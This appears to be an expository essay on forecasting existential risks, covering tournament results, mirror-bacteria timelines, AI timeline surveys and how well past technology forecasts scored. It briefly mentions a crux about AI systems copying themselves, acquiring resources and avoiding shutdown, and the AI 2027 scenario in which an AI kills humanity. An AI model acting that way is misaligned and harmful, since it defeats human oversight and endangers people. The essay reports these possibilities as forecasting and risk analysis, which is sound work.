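Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They find it less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

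People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks, though a group can agree and still be wrong.

Several participants offered more ordinary reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for a response and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another had wanted live calls instead of comment threads. Team members knew one another mostly by anonymous usernames. Anonymity protects people from being dominated by the most outspoken member of a group, but it may also make good arguments easy to ignore.

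People who gave a high risk from AI also tended to give high risks from disease and nuclear war. A belief that governments handle danger badly, for example, could raise all of a person's estimates, and so could a gloomy temperament. Either way, an expert's figures for several technologies are not independent pieces of evidence.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Each figure below is the probability they gave to what happened.

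| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, superforecasters and experts expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts had been $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. It would therefore be wrong to correct their forecasts by assuming that all technology arrives sooner than they expect.

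Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

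The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But a rule that predicts no change would have failed on the Olympiad question. Forecasters cannot know in advance which questions will be like that one, and a new extinction-level capability would be a similar break from the past.

### What a good record can and cannot settle

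Forecasters' accuracy in the tournament gives a reader no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 6% risk of extinction. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates.

Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. Someone who habitually expects little to change will score well on rare events and slow trends, and will also give a low risk of extinction whether or not the danger is real. That person's good record therefore does not support their low estimate. The AI questions raise the opposite problem. Experts did better on them, but correctly predicting when machines would solve Olympiad problems does not show that those machines will kill anyone.

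The result also does not prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, especially when a single surprise, faster progress in AI, decided several of them. That imprecision could hide a real but modest link.

More questions resolve in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. They cover global temperature, hydrogen and carbon capture again, deaths from nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. The results will show whether the people who did well by 2025 keep doing well, and whether accuracy over eight years is related to views about 2100.

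One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence that they forecast better. The result also depends on one person's choice of words, much as the bet between Rees and Pinker came to depend on statements by health agencies.

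### Looking for the questions that divide people

After the tournament, the institute took up the narrower question of what could happen by 2030 that would change people's minds about AI. In 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, the same 22 whose estimates differed 250-fold. They spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

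To find a crux, each person estimates the chance of an event and how high they would put the risk if it happened and if it didn't. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives an event a 25% chance. They might raise their estimate to 32% if it happened and lower it to 16% if it didn't. These figures are consistent because a quarter of 32 plus three-quarters of 16 is 20. Their estimate would move by 6 percentage points on average. The most useful cruxes would also bring the two sides closer together.

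One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' responses implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The discussions also did little to narrow it, as the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

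McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each person built a simple tree of future events, in which the outcome of one event changed the probabilities of later ones. The interviews produced 75 questions. Such questions can give both sides earlier feedback, but the 2023 group's small expected shift suggests that much of their disagreement concerns events after 2030, which questions due by then cannot settle.

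## The dates now given for mirror bacteria and superintelligent AI

The tournaments mostly produced probabilities of disaster. Specialists have also published dates for the invention of mirror bacteria, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and superintelligent AI, which would do every kind of mental work better than people. These dates are for the first working example of each, and showing that either could kill everyone takes a further argument.

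### Why an immune system might miss a mirror bacterium

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such part reversed. Given suitable food, it would live much as the ordinary version does, because its parts would still fit together.

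The molecules of mirror bacteria would interact poorly with those of other living things. Immune cells recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a receptor that binds a bacterial protein may not bind its mirror image. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. They would not need special adaptations to infect people, so the same organism might also infect animals and plants.

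The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be just as ineffective. Mirror bacteria could then persist in soil and water and infect people repeatedly. That would weaken one of the main reasons to expect survivors of a pandemic, which is that some communities would isolate themselves. Isolation works much less well against a disease that lives in the environment and attacks crops than against one that infected people carry. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that new drugs and vaccines should be possible, but that it is unlikely anyone could protect every affected species.

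Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a "substantial fraction" of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not predict human extinction, and many people could survive the outcome they described. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that some have gone further and spoken of an end to all life on Earth.

### The estimate of at least a decade

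The 2024 warning had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They judged that the ability to build these bacteria was "likely at least a decade away" and would take large investments and major technical advances.

They based this on what is still missing. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, compares the problem to cooking. The ingredients are mirror versions of everything a cell needs, and the recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from non-living parts. Scientists have made only some of the ingredients, and nobody has a working recipe even for an ordinary cell. Both lines of research continue for unrelated reasons. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, and building a simple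 cell would help explain how life works.

A mirror bacterium needs both, so its date is the later of their two dates. Suppose each has an even chance of being ready by 2040 (an invented figure). If progress on one is independent of progress on the other, the chance that both are ready by then is 25%. Anything that speeds up both, such as better AI, would raise that chance.

"At least a decade" has no upper limit, but two of the 38 authors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be difficult. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the 38, told its author that mirror bacteria were probably quite some way off, but added, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the geneticist George Church, also one of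 the 38, thinks that published work already gives a malicious person something to start from. That need not contradict the other estimates, since finishing could still take a decade or more.

The estimate has hardly changed since. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gave 10 to 30 years.

| Source | Published | Wait | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
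| Adamala and colleagues | December 2024 | At least 10 years | 2034 or later |
| Think Global Health | Early 2025 | 10 to 30 years | 2035 to 2055 |
| *The story of mirror life* | June 2025 | 10 to 50 years | 2035 to 2075 |
| WHO | February 2026 | At least 10 years | 2036 or later |
| Glickstein | November 2026 | 10 to 30 years | 2036 to 2056 |

If the first estimate was right and work had gone on as expected, the minimum wait should have fallen to about eight years by the end of 2026, but it is still given as ten. The simplest explanation is that ten is a round number and nobody meant it to be accurate to within two years. Later writers may also have copied the range without recalculating it. Either way, the table's five estimates are closer to one independent estimate, because most of the sources rely on the same technical report of almost 300 pages, which the 2024 group published alongside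 its warning.

### Objections to the danger

Critics have mostly disputed whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous, rather than the date. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, because short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks drug-resistant germs and diseases that jump from animals are probably the greater threat.

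The experiments so far do not settle this. Ireland reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but finds the evidence on immunity less certain. One immunity study, Kleinman's *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, concluded that the immune system recognises mirror peptides (short protein chains) poorly. A reviewer pointed out that the ordinary peptides in the same experiment had not produced a measurable response either. The result therefore could not show that mirroring made the difference. Researchers can repeat such tests with better controls and without making anything that can reproduce.

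A second objection is that mirror organisms would struggle to establish themselves in nature. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint, argues this using mathematical models. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, and established microbes would compete for the rest. In most of the models, the mirror organism grows too slowly to persist.

Six people who co-wrote the 2024 technical report replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They accept that mirror bacteria would find less food, but argue that the bacteria would also die less often. Most of the models assume that natural and mirror bacteria die at the same rate. If a model includes a predator that attacks only natural bacteria, the mirror bacteria can spread.

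A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. In a stable natural population, births and deaths balance. Let g be the mirror bacteria's birth rate as a share of the natural one, and m their death rate as a share of the natural one. Their numbers grow if

g > m

Suppose poor food halves the birth rate of mirror bacteria, so g is 0.5. If predators, viruses and other attackers that cannot harm them cause 70% of deaths among natural bacteria, m is 0.3 and the mirror bacteria spread. If those attackers cause only 30% of deaths, m is 0.7 and the mirror bacteria die out. These percentages are invented, but ecologists can measure the real ones without building a mirror organism. The preprint treats strong predation as a special case. Agashe and colleagues reply that it is normal in soils, surface waters and the bodies of animals, and their argument on that point seems stronger, since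 several of the preprint's own models support it. How much less food mirror bacteria would find in each of those places is still unknown.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop in Washington, records a wide range of opinion. One speaker said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. These were individual views, not findings of the Academies.

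### What scientists and governments have done

Researchers and funders began to oppose the creation of mirror life before the evidence about its risks was complete. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life. This was a reversal, because in 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related projects.

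Governments have moved more slowly. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, stresses the difference between single mirror molecules, which could be useful medicines, and anything that can copy itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, calls for internationally agreed "red lines". It also predicts that continued progress will make the work cheaper and easier, so that more people could attempt it. That would shorten the gap, also discussed for nuclear weapons, between the first build and the date when a small group could do the same.

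People disagree about where the red lines should go. Some scientists would ban building a mirror version of the machinery that makes a cell's proteins. Others want to use this machinery to manufacture drugs and think it is still a long way from a living cell. Oehm would draw the line well short of a complete organism, because crossing a later line even slightly could cause a disaster. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even the simplest rule, a moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life.

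For most weapons, years pass between the first working example and an arsenal that could kill on a vast scale. With mirror bacteria, however, it might be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but Adamala and colleagues expect that others could remove this safeguard far more easily than they could build the bacteria themselves. If so, the first-build, state and small-group dates might fall within a few years of one another.

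### Whether AI brings the date forward

The best-known argument that mirror bacteria could arrive sooner is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei quotes the technical report's estimate that mirror bacteria are one to a few decades away. He argues that an AI far more capable than any that existed at the time might find out how to make them much sooner, and might help someone do it, but he gives no new date.

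But he does say when such an AI might exist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its past rate. If both claims are right, ten years is no longer a safe minimum.

How far the date would move depends on how much of the remaining work AI can speed up. Nobody has published real figures for this, so the ones here are made up. Suppose that 20 years of work remained at the end of 2026, and that AI made research three times as fast from the end of 2030. The remaining 16 years of work would then take a little over five, finishing in early 2036 instead of 2046. If half of those 16 years were laboratory work that AI could not speed up, the work would finish in 2041. Glickstein's range was unchanged ten months after Amodei's essay, which suggests that specialists either have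 not yet accounted for faster AI in their estimates or think the range is wide enough to include it.

### How AI researchers' dates have moved

The longest series of dates for AI comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third. Each survey asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

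| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Wait | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed for six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of that change may be due to a different mix of respondents, since the 2023 survey covered more conferences, but such a large shift so quickly suggests that the earlier answers had little basis.

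The last column is another reason for caution. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, because jobs are made of tasks. Yet the 2023 respondents put the two events 69 years apart. People apparently picture something different when asked about whole occupations, and the wording of the question affects the forecast dates more than everything the field learned between 2016 and 2023.

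The same survey asked about dozens of narrower achievements. Respondents as a group placed only a few of them more than ten years away, after 2033. One of these was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, one such problem, was proved with AI in November 2026, so the forecast was at least seven years too late. The 2022 tournament's forecasters had made the same kind of mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad.

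Moving every other date earlier by the same proportion would be rash, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise quickly and learn from its errors. There is no such quick test for wiring a house or running a company. The missed forecast for mathematics is therefore better evidence about tasks with checkable answers than about "every task", though much of AI research lies somewhere in between.

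Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimates even further than the researchers did. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that in 2020 their median forecast put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away, and that by December 2024 the median was 2031. To count, a system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car. These tests are demanding, but they have no obvious connection with the ability to cause human extinction.

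### Positions at the end of 2026

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, with each generation speeding up work on the next. In one of the two endings, an AI kills humanity in 2030. The scenario was close to Kokotajlo's best guess at the time, but its dates were earlier than some of his co-authors expected.

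At the end of December 2025 they published a revised model with later dates. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that they now expected AI to code without human help in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in about 2034. The dates were later mainly because they expected less benefit from partial automation. An AI that does half of a researcher's work speeds up research only modestly, because the human half still takes time. The Guardian also said the revision gave no date for the destruction of humanity. The revision came out before AI's run of mathematical proofs in 2026, and before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster.

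Those proofs changed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI went very quickly from modest results in mathematics to solving famous problems, and that it could improve as quickly at AI research. The claim about AI research is weaker than the one about mathematics, as METR's failed attempt to get useful new tests from AI models suggests.

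The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. He gave a median of 2040 for full automation in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published later that month. He had explained his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), arguing that machine researchers would still need computing power for experiments, so adding more of them would not speed up progress without limit, and that AI still struggled with many things people find easy.

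Patel and Erdil disagree less than the ten-year gap between their dates suggests, because they are forecasting different things. Patel's date is for AI that matches experts in every field, while Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which requires robots that can do physical work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce a system better than any human expert before 2029, which is sooner than Patel expects AI to match experts.

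### From superhuman AI to extinction

None of these dates is for an extinction-level capability. An AI that matched every expert could still fail RAND's test, for example because it could not keep running without people. It might pass soon afterwards, with or without human help, but that claim needs a separate argument.

In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Most researchers therefore expected machines to surpass people at everything but thought humanity would probably avoid such an outcome.

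Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more worried. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026), Hubinger personally puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considers current models low-risk. Nearly all of the danger in that estimate would therefore come from systems that do not exist yet.

His estimate also implies a view about dates, because anyone who thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2036 must think it has more than a 10% chance of being able to by then. The less dangerous they think such an AI would be, the higher the second chance must be. A person with Erdil's median of 2040 gives full automation less than a 50% chance by 2036. If extinction could come only after full automation, that person could reach Hubinger's 10% only by believing that full automation by 2036 would have more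 than a 20% chance of leading to extinction by then. Someone who agreed with Patel could reach the same 10% while being much less pessimistic about what superhuman AI would do.

Hubinger's figure is far above the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2022 for extinction from AI by 2100. Four years of AI progress must explain some of the difference. But expecting advanced AI sooner probably would not have been enough to bring the superforecasters close to 10%, since their estimate stayed far below that even when they assumed advanced AI by 2070.

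### A list of steps against a trend

The date for mirror bacteria resembles the estimate that Britain's MAUD committee made in 1941, once physicists understood fission. Specialists know roughly which steps remain, and they can revise the date whenever a laboratory completes one. They can also tell when the last step is done by whether the bacterium reproduces. The estimate is weakest on how long each step will take, because nobody has done any of the remaining steps before and so there is no base rate for them.

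The AI dates rest on better measurements than the mirror bacteria dates, but their endpoint is much less clearly defined. METR can measure how quickly the length of tasks that AI completes has been doubling, but nobody knows which discoveries, if any, are needed to get from a current model to one that could kill everyone. Forecasters use their judgement instead, which is why their medians can move by several years within a few months while the range for mirror bacteria stays the same. That stability doesn't show that the range is accurate, because a range 20 years wide may not need to change even after a good deal of new evidence.

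People also have a stronger incentive to build superhuman AI than mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria that scientists could not get in other ways, so society would lose little by not making them. Superhuman AI could bring enormous profits and military advantages, and companies are spending heavily to build it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The 2024 warning seems to have affected the research it was forecasting. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The technical report's estimate assumed that science would progress as usual and nobody would raise concerns. Now that people have raised concerns and some funders have withdrawn, the actual date should be later than forecast, unless AI or a secret programme makes up for the lost work.

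This makes the forecast hard to score. If no mirror bacterium exists in 2056, it will be hard to tell whether the specialists were wrong about the science or the warning worked. Herman Kahn's forecast of a doomsday machine, which also depended on funding, is hard to score for a similar reason. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving a separate probability for each condition, for example a 50% chance by 2045 if funding continues as in 2019 and a 10% chance if the major funders refuse. Judges would then score only the forecast whose condition came true.

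Warnings about mirror bacteria can also bring forward the date when they could be built. Kalra and colleagues advise the American government to avoid statements that could create mistrust or start a competition. A state warned that mirror bacteria could devastate the world might conclude that a rival is working on them, or that it could itself control them as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues recommend openness between the United States and China for this reason, and a firm American commitment not to build mirror life even if others seem to be trying.

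There is some evidence that warnings about AI have sped up its development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had probably done more than anyone to speed up its arrival. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped the AI company DeepMind get early funding. Altman is not a neutral source, but he was describing his own field.

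Forecasts of fast progress can also affect what happens, even when they aren't warnings. Chip makers used Moore's law for decades as a schedule for their own research, which probably helped to keep it true. An investor who believes that AI will match every expert by 2030 has a reason to pay for the data centres it would need, and a government that believes this has a reason to race or to regulate. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which was written partly in the hope that it would not come true. Nobody has shown that it changed a decision. If it helps to bring about strict controls that delay AI, its dates will be wrong because people acted on the forecast.

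## How technology forecasts of ten to thirty-three years have scored

Most of the dates now given for mirror bacteria and superhuman AI are ten to thirty years away. Researchers have scored hundreds of older forecasts with horizons of about that length and found success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of this variation comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a success.

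### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, and 4 or 5 a mistake. About 45 of the 100 forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower.

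This rule is strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. But the futurist Andy Hines got a similar result when he graded the list himself. He found that 49 of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25 had come close. Counting the near misses would have raised the score to 74%.

The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. The forecasts they rated worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, which RAND's 1964 panel had also expected.

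Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct. In every other field, including defence and biotechnology, about 50% or fewer were correct. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because its components were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. If he is right, the 80% is a poor guide to how accurately people can forecast weapons or organisms that depend on a discovery nobody has made.

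Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They put 25 less likely innovations on a separate list and called them even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning a chance between 17% and 83%. Each of the 100 innovations on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance. If Kahn and Wiener had given each one 85%, their Brier score would have been about 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

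### Forecasts that name a year

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of its horizon. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late, and a twenty-year forecast up to six.

About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more. The sample had 310 verified forecasts across all horizons, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye and her co-authors excluded as outliers the few forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years, so the 14% covers only horizons of 11 to 20 years.

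One of the four, Carie Mullins, later led a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and RAND's 1964 study. The forecasts covered subjects including technology, population and the economy.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% |
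| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 42 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 94 | 36% |

Success rates no longer fell as the forecast horizon lengthened. One reason may be that the allowed error grows with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine years and still succeed. The success rate for 11 to 20 years was also more than twice the earlier 14%, even though the rule was the same. The technology forecasts did slightly better than average, at 37%, so the inclusion of other subjects doesn't explain the increase. Much of it must have come from the choice of documents, which Open Philanthropy had picked partly for their analytical rigour.

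After removing 12 extreme cases, Mullins found that 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts (56%) had come true at some date, but only 36% had come true within the margin. Both studies reported that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But researchers can measure an error in years only for events that have happened. This leaves out overdue events that still haven't happened, all of which were forecast too early, so long forecasts are probably more optimistic than the finding suggests.

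The rule also allows larger errors in forecasts of quantities that change faster. If a population grows by 1% a year, a forecast that is 10% too high comes true almost ten years late, which counts as a failure at a twenty-year horizon. If computers double in speed every two years, a forecast that is 100% too high comes true only two years late and counts as a success. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. The rule's larger allowance for fast-changing quantities may be part of the reason.

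### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more favorable result. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a policy book, an Army planning project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts they felt qualified to assess, with at least four judges for each forecast.

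The judges scored each forecast by the technology's readiness level, not by how widely armies used it, because use can depend on whether there is a war. The readiness scale has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 8, a complete system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, the system had reached level 8 in any technologically developed country, or was on sale or in experimental use there. Judges could give partial credit between 0 and 1.

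The average score was 0.76, but it varied widely between types of technology.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

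The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce a gap like this less than 1% of the time. Albright had found the same pattern in forecasts made a generation earlier, so it is one of the better-supported results in this literature.

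Some of the 81 forecasts were easy. The policy book, written in about 1999, predicted that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield. The 1991 thriller predicted that drones would serve as scouts, although Israeli and American forces had already used them that way. A few forecasts contradicted each other, so a perfect score was impossible. For example, the thriller had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the policy book said no ground or air platform would have one.

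Kott and Perconti posted their paper in July 2018, two years before the deadline, so the judges could not count anything that appeared later. This probably made the score slightly too low, because most of the forecasts were that something would exist.

They compared their result with one of the few other studies at such a long range. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

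### How 14% and 76% can both be right

Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that a new weapon would exist by 2010. The rule Fye and colleagues used allows an error of 30% of the 20-year horizon, or six years, so the weapon has to appear between 2004 and 2016. If the first fully tested example appears in 2002, the forecast fails under that rule because the weapon is eight years early, but it succeeds under Kott and Perconti's rule because the weapon exists by 2010.

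| Weapon first exists | Within 30% of the horizon | Exists by the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, before the forecast | Failure | Success |
| 2002 | Failure | Success |
| 2008 | Success | Success |
| 2014 | Success | Failure |
| 2025 | Failure | Failure |

The two rules can give 14% and 76% for the same set of forecasts. For example, out of 100 forecasts like this one, 68 of the weapons might appear before 2004, eight from 2004 to 2010, six from 2011 to 2016, and 18 later or never. The first rule would count the eight and the six, giving 14%, while the second would count the 68 and the eight, giving 76%.

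The real gap probably has other causes too, because this example works only if most of the weapons arrive very early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be late as early. If this was also true of their long forecasts, at most about half of the events could have happened by the stated year, so changing the rule on dates could not have raised the 14% above about 50%.

Much of the rest may depend on what has to happen for a forecast to count as correct. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti required only one working system anywhere in the world. They also gave partial credit and excluded statements too vague to assess.

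Their rule gives full marks to a 1990 forecast that a weapon will arrive in 2010 even if it arrives in 2002, leaving people 12 years to prepare instead of 20. Anyone using a forecast to plan a defence would want to know how often the technology came early, which a single success rate does not show.

### What the military score leaves out

Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with technologies too sensitive to assess from public sources. These exclusions cover nearly all the weapons seriously proposed as able to cause human extinction. Forecasts of physical technologies, the closest remaining comparison for a new bomb or pathogen, scored 0.65 instead of 0.76. Even 0.65 may be too high for forecasts of extinction-level weapons, since it comes from projects such as lighter tanks and guided shells that armies openly wanted and paid for.

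The score also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti say this may be a far more serious limitation than the difficulties their judges faced, and that most other studies share it. A list of weapons forecasts from 1930 could have scored 100% in 1950 without mentioning an atomic bomb.

Suppose that 100 important military technologies appeared by 2020 and the five sources had predicted 60 of them (both numbers are invented). The forecasts could still score 0.76, because the score would leave out the 40 technologies the sources missed. That may be acceptable to someone looking for the best research to fund, but not to someone trying to prevent extinction, because one missed technology could matter more than all the correct forecasts together.

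### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, hired Arb Research to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to answer a common objection to forecasts about advanced AI, that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the future. He chose these three because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

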